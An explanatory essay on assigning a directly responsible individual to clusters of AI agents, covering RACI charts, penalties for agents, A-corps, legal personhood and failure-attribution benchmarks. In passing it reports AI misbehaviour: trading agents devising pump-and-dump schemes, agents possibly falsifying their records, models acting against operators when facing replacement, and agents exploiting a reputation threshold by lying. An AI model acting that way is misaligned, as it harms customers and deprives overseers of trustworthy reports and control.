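# Directly responsible individuals for groups of AI agents: who answers for automated work in an organisation

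## What is a directly responsible individual, and how did the role come to be applied to AI agents?

A directly responsible individual (DRI) is the one named person who answers for the success or failure of a project, whether or not that person does the work. The term comes from Apple, and other technology companies have adopted it. Firms now also give work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over several steps and act through software tools. Some managers and writers propose making a DRI accountable for that work. They reason that an agent has no job, money or reputation to lose, so someone who could lose these things must answer for the result.

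A common source for the definition is GitLab's *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, a page in the software company's public staff handbook. GitLab gives every project one DRI, who must complete it or find the resources to do so. That person may be an executive, a team leader or someone who does the whole job alone. The DRI should consult the teams involved before deciding. The DRI does not have to explain the decision to the people who gave input or, as GitLab co-founder Sid Sijbrandij puts it, convince them. His reason is that at companies where a DRI must convince everyone, he has seen people run projects in secret to avoid the argument.

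This exemption covers decisions but not results. A GitLab DRI can reject a colleague's advice without explanation, but is usually blamed when the project goes wrong.

A DRI can be responsible for only part of a project. For a new product feature, GitLab makes the product manager DRI for prioritisation and the engineering manager DRI for delivery. In rare cases, someone other than the DRI may make the final decision because an initiative involves three or more functions, or could cost a lot of money or hurt the company's reputation. The DRI can argue against that decision, but must carry it out if the argument fails, and still answers for the execution.

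### Apple and the Forstall case

GitLab credits Apple with coining the term "directly responsible individual" (DRI). Lashinsky (2011) confirms that Apple used the term but does not say when the practice began or who named it. His article, *How Apple works*, appeared in the 23 May 2011 issue of *Fortune* and drew on the magazine's dozens of interviews with former employees and others close to the company, few of whom would speak on the record. By then, "DRI" was everyday speech inside Apple. The DRI's name often appeared on a meeting's agenda, and one former employee said that any effective meeting had an action list with a DRI next to each item. People looking for the right contact would ask, "Who's the DRI on that?"

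He places the role in a culture that Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, taught to each new vice president with a story about a janitor. The janitor stops emptying Jobs's bin because someone has changed the locks. That excuse is acceptable from a janitor but not from a vice president, because somewhere on the way up "reasons stop mattering". Jobs was talking about people, but the standard would be harsh for anyone in charge of agents, who could not excuse a failure by saying "the software did it".

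The usual example of the role at work is Scott Forstall, who ran Apple's mobile software. In September 2012 (GitLab wrongly dates the episode to 2011), Apple replaced Google's maps on the iPhone with its own Maps app, which users found full of errors. Elmer-DeWitt (2012) reported in *Tim Cook apologizes for Apple’s new Maps app* that Cook, Jobs's successor, apologised to customers on 28 September and pointed them to competitors' maps. On 29 October Apple (2012) announced that Forstall would leave the following year and that another executive, Eddy Cue, would take over Maps and the voice assistant Siri. In *Inside Apple’s major shakeup*, published the same day, Lashinsky (2012) named Forstall as the DRI on both products and took his departure as a sign that Apple's culture was intact.

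The reason Forstall left Apple is less certain than retellings suggest. GitLab says Apple forced him out after he refused to sign the Maps apology. Apple gave no reason in its announcement, and Lashinsky said only that he had heard about the refusal. The *New York Times*, in a passage that Gruber (2012) quoted, attributed the account to unnamed people, who also described mounting tension between Forstall and other executives. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Apple asked him to resign after the refusal, according to ABC News' *Apple's iOS Chief Ousted for Refusal to Apologize for Maps, Says WSJ* (2012). In an interview that Mangalindan (2012) excerpted in *Today in Tech* that December, Cook talked about collaboration. The refusal probably happened, since three newsrooms carried it, but a feud among executives would explain the departure about as well as the problems with Maps.

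Whatever the cause, these roles fell to different people. A whole team built Apple Maps, Forstall was its DRI and left the company, and Cook signed the apology. The person responsible for a product within a company doesn't have to be the one who answers to customers for it.

### The role beside a RACI matrix

Project managers already had a tool for this problem, the RACI matrix. It is a grid with tasks down one side and people along the top, and each cell holds a letter for Responsible, Accountable, Consulted or Informed. The Project Management Institute, a professional body for project managers, gives the standard meanings in *Stakeholder Management and RACI* (2026). Responsible people do the work, and a task can have several of them. Exactly one person is Accountable, who owns the outcome and answers for it. Consulted people give their views beforehand, and Informed people are told afterwards.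 The institute warns that naming two Accountable people leads to an argument and naming none leads to the task being neglected.

GitLab reduced RACI's four roles to three, which it calls DRI, Consulted, Informed (DCI). The DRI is both the Responsible and the Accountable person. Consultation is still two-way and informing one-way, and at GitLab the Informed include everyone in the company. Merging the roles works well when the DRI does the task, but GitLab also allows a DRI to do none of the hands-on work, and DCI then has no role for whoever does it. This hardly matters among human colleagues. It matters more when agents do the work, because an agent is never accountable for the task it does, and RACI at least keeps the two roles separate.

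The Project Management Institute's guidance of July 2026 lets an agent be Responsible for bounded, rules-based tasks, such as drafting a report or sorting support tickets, but never Accountable. In its sample matrix for a weekly project update, an agent drafts the text and flags sensitive content. The project manager reviews and sends the update, and is Accountable for every task.

Profit.co, a software vendor, argues that an agent should not hold even the Responsible role. A cell with an agent's name in it looks as complete as one with a person's, so the chart can hide that nobody owns the work. This is a fair warning about a matrix in which agents have replaced people, but it applies less to the institute's version, where every row must also name a person.

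### A cluster of agents that pays refunds

An agent cluster is a group of AI agents that work towards one outcome, often passing tasks to each other. Take an imaginary online shop that uses one for refunds. The first agent reads the customer's message and pulls up the order. It passes the case to a second agent, which compares it with the refund policy and decides whether to pay and how much. A third sends the money through the payment system and writes to the customer. No employee touches a routine claim. The shop has made its head of customer service the DRI for refunds, and the two charts would describe the arrangement like this:

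| Who | RACI | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| The three agents | Responsible | No letter |
| Head of customer service | Accountable | DRI |
| Finance and legal staff | Consulted | Consulted |
| Support staff | Informed | Informed, along with everyone else |

Suppose the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, but nobody updates the policy text that the second agent uses. Over a weekend, the cluster rejects 300 valid claims. Each agent followed its instructions, so who has to do what on Monday?

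Accountability is the duty to explain a result and bear its consequences, and it belongs to the head of customer service. Although she wrote none of the instructions and was at home when the refusals went out, she has to tell her boss what happened. If the shop takes the role seriously, her bonus or job may depend on it.

The engineers who configure and maintain the agents are their technical owners. They can find and correct the stale policy text and show how the error passed from one agent to the next, but it is not their job to decide whether the shop should reopen all 300 cases and add a voucher. The Project Management Institute divides responsibility the same way in emergencies. When an agent does something unexpected, it says, the problem should go to the human accountable for the business process, not to a technical specialist by default. It advises firms to name that person before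 the agent starts work, because otherwise everyone assumes that the AI team is handling the problem.

Oversight means watching, checking and stopping the agents. At this shop, a weekend supervisor reads a sample of decisions and can halt the cluster with a switch. The head of customer service can delegate this work, and usually must, because she cannot read every claim. If the supervisor misses the pattern, oversight has failed, and the head of customer service answers for having arranged it badly.

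Liability is a legal duty, imposed by a court or regulator, to compensate someone or take a punishment. The firm cannot assign it with a chart. A customer with a valid claim would ordinarily pursue the shop, which owes the money, whoever is listed in the Accountable column. Few US laws or rulings mention AI agents explicitly, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), but existing principles suggest that companies will have to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do. The duty to explain fits awkwardly with GitLab's rule, under which a DRI may not have to give colleagues reasons for a decision. The company may still have to give those reasons to a judge, so somebody must be able to supply them.

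In a three-person start-up, the founder might be the DRI, technical owner and overseer at once. Distinguishing the roles is still useful because she can do one well and another badly. For example, she might have configured the agents flawlessly but never looked at a refusal.

### Willison's rule and the IBM slide

In a short note published on 12 July 2026, *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he does not think an agent should ever be considered the DRI for a project, because humans can take accountability for their actions and machines cannot (Willison, 2026). His view would exclude even a fourth agent that supervises the other three. Willison had looked for a definition of the term and thought GitLab's was the best he found. His position is more a conviction than a worked-out argument, and he wrote that the role "feels uniquely human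 to me".

He also pointed readers to a well-known image of a page from a 1979 IBM training course. The page states that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

There is little evidence of where the page came from. Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) traces the image to a social media post of 17 February 2017. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects other known details. The account that posted the image said it came from internal training in 1979. Jonty Wareing, who investigated the page, told Willison that someone had found it among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched for the presentation several times at Wareing's request without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never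 reached the archive. A participant in the forum Metabunk quotes an IBM web article of January 2025 that credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". Unless IBM has since found the manual, that credit is probably based on the image. The evidence for the date and origin is therefore one anonymous account's word. Both are plausible, and nobody has shown the page to be a fake, but it is weak evidence of what IBM as a company believed in 1979.

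The page is also stricter than Willison, because it forbids a computer to make any management decision. If paying out the shop's money counts as a management decision, the second refund agent breaks the page's rule on every claim. Willison's rule would allow that agent, provided that a person answers for its decisions. Most firms that use agents need Willison's weaker rule, because an agent that decides nothing saves them little work.

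Masley disputes the premise that the two share. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, he replies that people hold computers to much higher standards than they hold each other, and can monitor and correct them far more invasively. He argues that a computer does escape social punishment, but that punishment was only ever a means to an end. He has a point about correction, since the shop can rewrite its second agent in an afternoon and no employer can do that to a clerk. But a person, not the agent, has to notice the 300 refusals, decide that they were wrong and have the agent corrected. The purpose of the DRI role is to identify that person. Whether penalties could ever work on the agent itself is a separate question.

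Apple and GitLab designed the role for teams of people. GitLab, for example, wants a DRI who listens well, stays calm under deadlines, can give feedback to teammates who report to a different manager, and keeps the team motivated. Little of this applies to a cluster of agents. The use of the role for agents is recent, and documented cases are few. In its *Guiding Principles* for AI, GitLab tells employees to let AI handle execution-heavy tasks while they "stay accountable as the DRI" and choose how much to delegate. The payments company Block also uses DRIs in its reorganisation around AI. The Project Management Institute offers a sample matrix, and Willison offers an opinion. These are rules and proposals, not cases in which an agent failed and the named person answered for it.

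## Why can an AI agent not be fired or penalised, and could it be made so?

A firm can switch off an agent in seconds. But firing an employee also affects the people who stay. They check invoices and turn up on time partly because they want to keep their jobs. Whether a penalty could affect an agent in the same way depends on how the threat of dismissal works on people, which economists explain with a fairly simple model.

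### How the threat of dismissal works

The economist Gary Becker formalised the idea in 1968. In his account, as *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises it, a rational person obeys a rule when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the expected benefit. Suppose an employee gains *g* by skipping a check. Her employer catches her with probability *p*, and she then loses something worth *L*. The threat deters her if

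*pL* > *g*

Suppose an accounts clerk is tempted to skip verifying a supplier's bank details, and avoiding that tedious work is worth $200 to her. Her employer would catch her 5% of the time. If caught, she would lose her job, and having to look for another would leave her $30,000 worse off. Her expected loss is 0.05 × $30,000 = $1,500, so she does the check. She would still do it if the employer caught only 1% of skipped checks, because the expected loss would be $300.

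Closer monitoring can make up for a small penalty. But if *L* is zero, the expected loss is zero whatever *p* is, so even an employer that catches every skipped check deters nobody.

The $30,000 needs some explaining, since a job is not automatically worth more than the alternative. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz took up this problem in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). If a sacked worker could walk into an identical job the next morning, dismissal would cost her nothing. Each firm therefore pays more than it needs to attract staff, so that its workers have something to lose. When every firm does this, wages rise and firms hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment makes dismissal painful even though all the firms pay the same. A worker in their model makes an effort only if

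*w* ≥ *w̄* + *e* + (*e*/*q*)(*b*/*u* + *r*)

Here *w* is her wage, *w̄* her income when unemployed, *e* the burden of the effort on her, and *q* the rate at which the firm catches shirkers. In the last bracket, *b* is the rate at which jobs end for unrelated reasons, *u* is the unemployment rate, and *r* is how heavily she discounts the future. The firm has to pay her more if her job will probably end soon anyway, if she could easily find another, or if she cares little about the future.

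People follow rules for reasons other than fear of a penalty, and a penalty can backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's argument that people obey laws mainly because they see the authority behind the laws as legitimate. It also cites a study in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine. The parents treated the fine as a price for being late. So the clerk may verify the bank details because she thinks it is her job, with the $1,500 only as a backstop.

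### What the model takes for granted

In the model, the worker who broke the rule is still around to be punished, has something to lose, and thinks ahead. A firm can't assume any of this about an agent.

Lasting identity is the hardest to establish. A clerk who skips a check in March is still the same person when her employer sacks her in May. It is less clear what the refund shop would sack for its 300 wrongful refusals. The language model probably belongs to a supplier that rents it to many other companies, and the running copies that handled the claims may have stopped as each case closed. If the shop deleted the agent and set up a new one with the same model and the same out-of-date policy text, the replacement would in effect be the same worker.

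To change behaviour, a penalty has to fall on whatever unit has the goals that the penalty would frustrate. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. In one version, everyone blames Anna whenever Betty misbehaves. Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, so the punishment never changes Betty's behaviour. In another version, the twins want the same things and neither minds which of them succeeds. Anna will then happily confess to whatever Betty did, and may give Betty her savings before a court can take them. Nobody knows how to find the right unit to penalise among AI agents. Seventeen copies of one model working on a job might be one agent or seventeen. An operator can also replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left.

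An agent has no salary or savings to lose and no rent to pay. It also doesn't gain a free afternoon by skipping a check, so *g* might be zero along with *L*. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an agent's reward function, the score that training teaches it to maximise, so that it doesn't shirk. Monitoring and enforcement against shirking would then be unnecessary.

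Hadfield and Koh warn that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. Developers specify its goal incompletely, much as contracts leave things out, and the agent may pursue something that only resembles the goal. Arbel and colleagues cite trading agents that arrived at pump-and-dump schemes, in which a trader inflates a share's price and then sells, although no human had asked for this. Such agents break the rule because it is a good way to score well, not because they are lazy.

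The 300 refusals are a different case again, because the agent gained nothing and followed the policy it had. A threat would have done little good, just as threats do little to prevent people's honest mistakes, except perhaps by making them double-check their work.

The threat of a penalty also depends on the agent's concern for the future. An agent that settles one claim, keeps no memory of it and stops cannot suffer a loss later. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, *b* is the rate at which jobs end regardless of how well the worker performs, and here it is very high because the job ends within minutes. A firm could fix that problem by keeping an agent running for months and giving it a memory, but it would still be unclear whether the prospect of a loss in May affects what the agent does in March.

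Arbel and colleagues argue that sanctions would work on an AI agent even if it felt no fear. Agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, so a competent agent will avoid a sanction that gets in the way of its goal, provided that it learns about the sanction while it is working. Even *E. coli* bacteria, they note, move towards nutrients and away from toxins. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that incentives require consciousness. But the bacterium responds to a toxin already in the water around it, while an agent threatened with dismissal would have to respond to something that may never happen. That would take settled preferences, and the evidence that models have them is disputed. Hadfield and Koh cite one set of experiments in which language models chose as though they were maximising expected utility, and another that casts doubt on whether their preferences are stable or steerable.

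### What a firm can do to an agent

A firm that is unhappy with an agent can switch it off, replace it, cut its permissions or have it retrained. These measures are useful, but none works by deterrence.

Switching the agent off stops the damage. If the refund shop's weekend supervisor had halted the cluster on Saturday morning, most of the 300 customers would have avoided a wrong answer. But when someone turned it back on, it would have treated the next claim the same way.

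Replacing the agent looks most like dismissal. The shop might switch to another supplier's model, but its decisions would improve only if the new model were better. Losing the work would not change how the old model behaves. Its supplier would lose a paying customer, however, so the threat of replacement can discipline the supplier.

Permissions limit the damage an agent's mistakes can do. The shop could bar its payment agent from sending more than $100 without a person's approval. This limit holds whether or not it appears in the agent's instructions.

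Retraining comes closest to punishment, and developers use the word "penalty" for it. When a model produces a bad output in training, the training process gives it a negative reward and adjusts it to make similar outputs less likely. This changes behaviour, but may not change it in the intended way. Arbel and colleagues compare the model to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room and then assumes the bedroom is allowed. Retraining also differs from deterrence, because it alters the system after the bad output, while the clerk does her check to avoid a penalty that nobody has imposed yet. Many firms rent their models and can't retrain them, so they edit the instructions instead.

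Each of these measures usually depends on a person spotting the problem first. The clerk does her checks even though her employer would miss 95% of any she skipped, but an agent that has started to skip checks will carry on until somebody notices. This diligence is a large part of what a firm gives up when it moves work from people to agents, and the firm has to compensate with tests before launch and oversight afterwards.

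A threat is not always inert, either: models facing replacement in simulations have sometimes acted against their operators.

### Experiments with threats and rewards

The easiest way to threaten an agent is to write the threat into its instructions. Researchers have tried this, as well as promises of money and appeals to do well, with mixed results.

Companies often write lines such as "you are graded on accuracy" into an AI system's standing instructions, assuming that this will shape its behaviour. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested verbal incentives of this kind in four tasks and found that they did not change the agents' behaviour in any of them. It advises companies to change the reward signal or the structure of the task instead, which is consistent with the difference between retraining an agent and warning it. The result applies to verbal incentives with no real consequences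 attached, and the paper explicitly does not claim that incentives in general have no effect.

Money didn't improve performance either in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). Offering money to Mistral 7B, a small model, lowered its performance by about 2%. Threatening it with a loss of money made no significant difference to performance, although the model's own rating of its motivation before the task rose from 81 to 89 and its answers grew about 4% longer. Mistral 7B is much weaker than the models that firms now use as agents, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

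Plain encouragement can work, however. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. Some prompts included a passage stressing the importance of the competition and the need to perform well. This passage improved the output in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, and judges preferred the answers written with it 77% of the time. The effect was weakest in translation, where it appeared for four of the seven models.

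This makes it hard to show that threats work. "You will be shut down if you skip the check" is a threat, but it also signals that the check matters. If the model then does the check, that signal might be the whole reason, in which case the firm could have had the same result by asking.

The same confusion affects an earlier test of threats, Samancioglu's *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025), which collected 3,390 responses from versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. He reported significant harm in about a third of the conditions and significant improvement in nearly a fifth. Several of his "threats" are hardly threats, such as telling the model that it is the expert or that a deadline is urgent. Many of his measures also capture style. One of the largest improvements he reported was a 1,302% increase in the length of an answer to a Python sorting task, which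 most programmers would not consider an improvement. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether threats make a model more correct.

In another group of experiments, agents can punish each other. In a public goods game, each player decides how many tokens to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone, so a selfish player can contribute nothing and still benefit. People contribute far more when they can pay to punish each other. In the human study that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used for comparison, they contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round. The paper's model agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less in the final round when they could punish, depending on the size of the model. They tended to punish whoever had contributed most, so it is not surprising that punishment failed to encourage generosity. They also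 showed almost no sign of retaliating against a player that had punished them in the previous round.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an earlier study, found more cooperation. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, against 18.3 for people, and nearly all of the agents chose to join the group that allowed sanctions. However, every model tested used reward more than punishment, while people used punishment more than reward, by a ratio of 1.66. The researchers doubted whether the models understood deterrence.

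The best evidence that AI agents might respond to penalties comes from *Law in Silico* (2025), in which a language model simulated the citizens of several countries. As the perceived severity of punishment rose, the simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell. But the model's task was to imitate people, who do respond to punishment. In one country, the simulated rate of prostitution was about the same whether the prompt left out punishment or described it as minimal, which suggests that the model was relying on what it had learned about that society. The model can evidently predict that the threat of prison will deter a thief, but this doesn't show that an agent handling refunds would respond to the threat of its own removal, although it might imitate an anxious employee if instructed to.

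All these experiments used either written threats or tokens in a game. They show that a firm shouldn't rely on stern wording, but not how an agent would behave if it had real money to lose and a long future in which the loss would affect it.

### Posting money for an agent

If the problem is that *L* is zero, a firm could try to raise it by setting money aside in the agent's name. The legal theorist Ugo Pagallo and others have called such a fund a "digital peculium". In Roman law, a *peculium* was property that a master let an enslaved person manage and trade with. Creditors could claim against the master up to the value of the fund, which gave them some security and limited the master's risk. A modern version could be a cash bond, or an insurance policy that pays out when the agent does harm.

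The size of the fund matters a great deal, for reasons Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person is judgment-proof when she has too few assets to pay for the harm she might cause. Any loss above what she owns falls on somebody else, so she has too little reason to avoid it.

Suppose a check costs $200 and skipping it creates a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss to a stranger. The expected harm is $1,000, so the check is worth doing, and anyone who would have to pay for the full loss would do it. Someone with only $10,000 can lose no more than that, so her expected loss is $100 and she saves money by skipping the check. She would need more than $20,000 to lose before the check was worth its cost to her, or more than $40,000 if victims could prove their case only half the time.

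Even a fund large enough to provide the right incentive may not cover the victim's loss. In the simple case, $25,000 is enough incentive, but it leaves someone who loses $100,000 still $75,000 short. A firm that chooses the amount itself will tend to choose a low one, so lawmakers sometimes set minimum assets or require insurance. Insurance compensates the victim but gives the insured party less reason to be careful. The insurer can partly correct this by inspecting the agent's records and charging more for a badly run system.

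But the firm would pay the higher premium, and it also put up the bond. If a court takes $25,000 from the agent's fund, the agent will behave as before unless its decisions depend on the fund's balance. Developers could arrange that, for example by training the agent to avoid losing money from the fund. A firm that can do this reliably could probably also train the agent to do the check. The fund might be useful where nobody can list all the necessary checks in advance and the agent has to judge how much care to take. Otherwise, the fund mainly compensates victims and gives the firm a reason to watch its agents, and an ordinary fine or damages award could do both.

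Loss of reputation can penalise even an agent that has no bank account. A marketplace can show a badly behaved seller to fewer buyers, whether the seller is a person or an agent. This only works if records of an agent's behaviour stay linked to it. Hadfield and Koh note that agents might erase or falsify their records, and ask whether one accidental breach of contract should blacklist an agent permanently.

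*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested a scheme of this kind with agents acting as merchants. Complaints from buyers lower a merchant's reputation. Because some buyers complain about honest merchants too, the scheme ignores complaints up to a threshold, and that leaves room for a careful cheat. Let *f* be the share of a merchant's claims that are false, *d* the chance of a complaint about a false claim, and *c* the chance of a complaint about a true one. The overall complaint rate is *fd* + (1 − *f*)*c*. If the threshold is a margin *m* above the rate for honest merchants, or *c*(1 + *m*), then the most a merchant can lie without any penalty is

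*f* = *mc* / (*d* − *c*)

With *c* at 5%, *d* at 55% and a margin of 50%, a merchant could lie 5% of the time without penalty. Under the formula, this allowance grows when buyers detect fewer lies or complain more often about honest merchants. On the study's scale, the harm from a perfect cheat was 0.023 in normal conditions and 0.125 when false complaints quadrupled.

When the researchers told the agents to exploit the threshold, the agents made false claims between 47% and 77% of the time, and their reputations collapsed. The scheme limited the damage mostly by steering buyers away, much as cutting the agents' permissions would. The agents cheated less effectively than a rational cheat, which would have lied less to keep its customers. The revenue they lost would belong to whoever owned them.

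### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues want to go further and put the fund inside a legal entity that agents run, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. People would own it, and a public registry would record their names. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its owner would give a secure digital key to an AI manager, which could issue limited passes to other agents. One pass might let an agent read settings but not change them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each pass against the registry before doing business. The law would treat anything done with a valid pass as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not defend itself by blaming a rogue agent lower down.

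The proposal aims to give AI agents a "thin" identity, which links every action to a human who can answer for it. It also aims to establish a "thick" identity, meaning a lasting unit that has coherent goals and that a court can penalise.

The best argument for penalising agents directly, even though penalising their users would be simpler, is that penalties on users will not prevent harm they couldn't have foreseen. People who say "just hold the human responsible" tend to overlook this. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company should pay if it encouraged him or hired him carelessly, but its managers can't read his mind or watch him all day. He knows what he is planning and can prevent it simply by not doing it. An agent whose user has taken reasonable care is in a similar position to that employee.

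The A-corp is supposed to get round the puzzle about copies by having them all draw on one account, so that nobody has to decide whether 17 copies are one agent. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs money and computing power to pursue it, and it can't run at all without computing power. The AI manager therefore has reason to guard the A-corp's assets and to share broad powers only with agents whose goals match its own. If one of them breaks the law, the A-corp pays damages, which leaves them all with less money to pursue their goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and disappear.

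The A-corp's incentive depends on the agents getting some use out of the money. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner could take all the profit as dividends and wind the entity up. They reply that an owner whose A-corp performs well might choose to pay its agents a "salary", meaning permission to spend some of the assets on the agents' own goals. Few finance directors would approve that. Without a salary, an agent's only stake in the A-corp is that a fine might stop it from finishing its work. That could be enough to motivate an agent that plans months ahead, but probably not one that processes a refund and stops.

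Arbel and colleagues also offer an online simulation in which real models adapt their behaviour as the expected payoffs from legal penalties change. It shows that models can reason about a penalty described to them. But the four tasks in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* give reason to be careful about assuming that models will act on a penalty while working on another task.

The proposal also faces Shavell's problem, because it gives owners limited liability by default, so they can lose only what they invested. If the refund shop put $20,000 into an A-corp whose agents then sent $80,000 of other people's money to the wrong accounts, the victims would bear $60,000 of the loss unless a court held the shop itself liable. Arbel and colleagues expect courts to do this when an owner has put in too little capital or is hiding a fraud, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed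 a need for it. Bankruptcy also comes after the harm, so it does little to help if the first mistake is very large.

Nobody can set up an A-corp today, because neither the registry nor the law behind it exists. Wyoming and Tennessee do recognise organisations governed by software, which Arbel and colleagues treat as a precedent. They don't think voluntary adoption will be enough, because a pedestrian can't check an AI-driven vehicle's registration before it hits them, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to ask questions. They would eventually require agents to register and businesses to check the registration. Linking each agent to a named owner seems a sound part of the plan to build on, and it would work even if agents turned out to be indifferent to money.

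### Legal personhood

An A-corp is one way to let courts treat an agent as a legal person. Hadfield and Koh describe legal personhood as one of two routes to accountability. The other is to register every agent to a human or company that answers for all its actions, but they doubt the law would readily blame people for conduct they could neither foresee nor control. Personhood avoids that difficulty, but the agent then needs assets that a court can seize, which again raises the question of who supplied them.

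*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats as irrelevant the common objection that software can't be a person because it isn't conscious. It describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart, so that an agent could be open to sanctions without, for instance, having a vote. Its best example comes from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused. Nobody thinks the ship is guilty, but the court can seize it in the harbour, while its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

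The comparison is most helpful for an agent that no longer has an owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its builder dies, and causes harm years later. A court that seized its funds could compensate the victim and stop the system from running, both worthwhile results that don't involve deterring the agent.

The comparison with arresting a ship is weaker for a firm's own agents. Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owner because ships are expensive and the owner wants the ship back. If a court "arrests" an agent, the company can start another copy the same day, unless the order also covers the copies or the money behind them.

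Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, uses Promise Theory, a method for analysing systems made of independent parts. Its basic rule is that each part can make promises only about its own behaviour, so whatever receives an instruction or suggestion is responsible for what it does next. If a language model proposes something foolish and the agent software around it carries out the proposal, the agent software is responsible, because it could have refused. Burgess thinks the law could extend responsibility to agents where tracing a decision to a human becomes impractical. He can imagine society treating an agent first as an object, then as something like a child, and eventually as a responsible individual.

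This is responsibility in the causal sense, close to "Responsible" in a RACI matrix. It can help establish which part of a system went wrong, but it doesn't give that part anything to lose, and Burgess leaves each society to decide how to administer justice. In his list of responsibilities, he assigns "ultimate responsibility" for an agent to its owner.

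## Why make one person answer for the whole group of agents?

If agents can't answer for their own work, a person must, though not necessarily the same person every time. Choosing that person after something goes wrong is difficult, even if it sounds fairer than picking someone in advance. The firm would have to find out which agent made the mistake before it could hold whoever was behind that agent to account. The agents in a cluster build on each other's work, so the mistake a customer sees may have started many steps earlier.

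*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. At step 12, a web-browsing agent fetched a table of rankings. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, and counted *Wonder Woman 1984*, just below it, as part of the top ten. Step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six. The table was correct and the last step only repeated the mistake, but someone who saw only the answer might blame that step or the agent that fetched the table.

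### Finding the agent at fault

Researchers call this search "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test for it, the Who&When dataset. The dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, 126 of them assembled by an algorithm. Three experts divided up the runs and looked in each for the "decisive error", a mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. If a run had several, they chose the earliest. The work took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, and the experts were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels.

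Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to do the same job in three ways. A model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log identified the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, while going step by step identified the right step most often, but only 14.2% of the time.

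Those figures are now out of date. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues reported identifying the right agent in 72.3% of the same 184 runs and the right step in 52.7%. In their method, a model maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces the failure through that map. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also look for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress. On the one hand-built system, they identified the right agent 74.1% of the time but the right step only 32.8% of the time. On the algorithm-built systems, the figures were 66.7% and 50.0%.

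Tracing where information came from doesn't always show which agent made a mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent that repeats a false claim may have misread a sound source or faithfully passed on another agent's mistake. Its method therefore also checks how agents used what they received at selected hand-offs. In four sets of runs, this raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over tracing alone. Across five sets, the method's accuracy averaged 66.8% for identifying the agent at fault and 57.6% for the step. Analysing all 1,228 failed runs cost an estimated $1.90, so price is unlikely to stop a firm from trying this.

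Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failures, which its creators made by planting an error in a run that had succeeded. On a sample of its text runs, Deng and colleagues identified the right agent 85.4% of the time and the right step 80.3% of the time. Much of that improvement probably comes from the benchmark. One model that read each log in full found the right step in 69.7% of the newer runs and 17.9% of the original ones. Planted errors seem to be much easier to find than errors that agents make on their own.

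A firm that used the best of these methods on natural failures would still blame the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time. That can be good enough for engineers who need to know where to start, because Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods, applied to many failures of the hand-built system, correctly identified the agent that caused the most. But anyone deciding whose bonus to cut has to be right about the particular case.

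Accuracy will probably keep improving, but some cases would remain ambiguous even with a perfect method. Suppose another agent should have checked the film count and didn't. Correcting that omission would also have saved the run, and the checker escapes blame only because, by convention, the earliest error counts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with an expert-labelled benchmark that allows for several perspectives on one failure.

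The bigger limitation is that these methods choose only among the participants in a log. When the refund shop's cluster rejected 300 valid claims, the decisive error in each case was the second agent's decision, since the customer would have been paid if it had decided differently. But that agent was following outdated policy text. The log doesn't include the person who forgot to update the text or the manager who never gave anyone that job.

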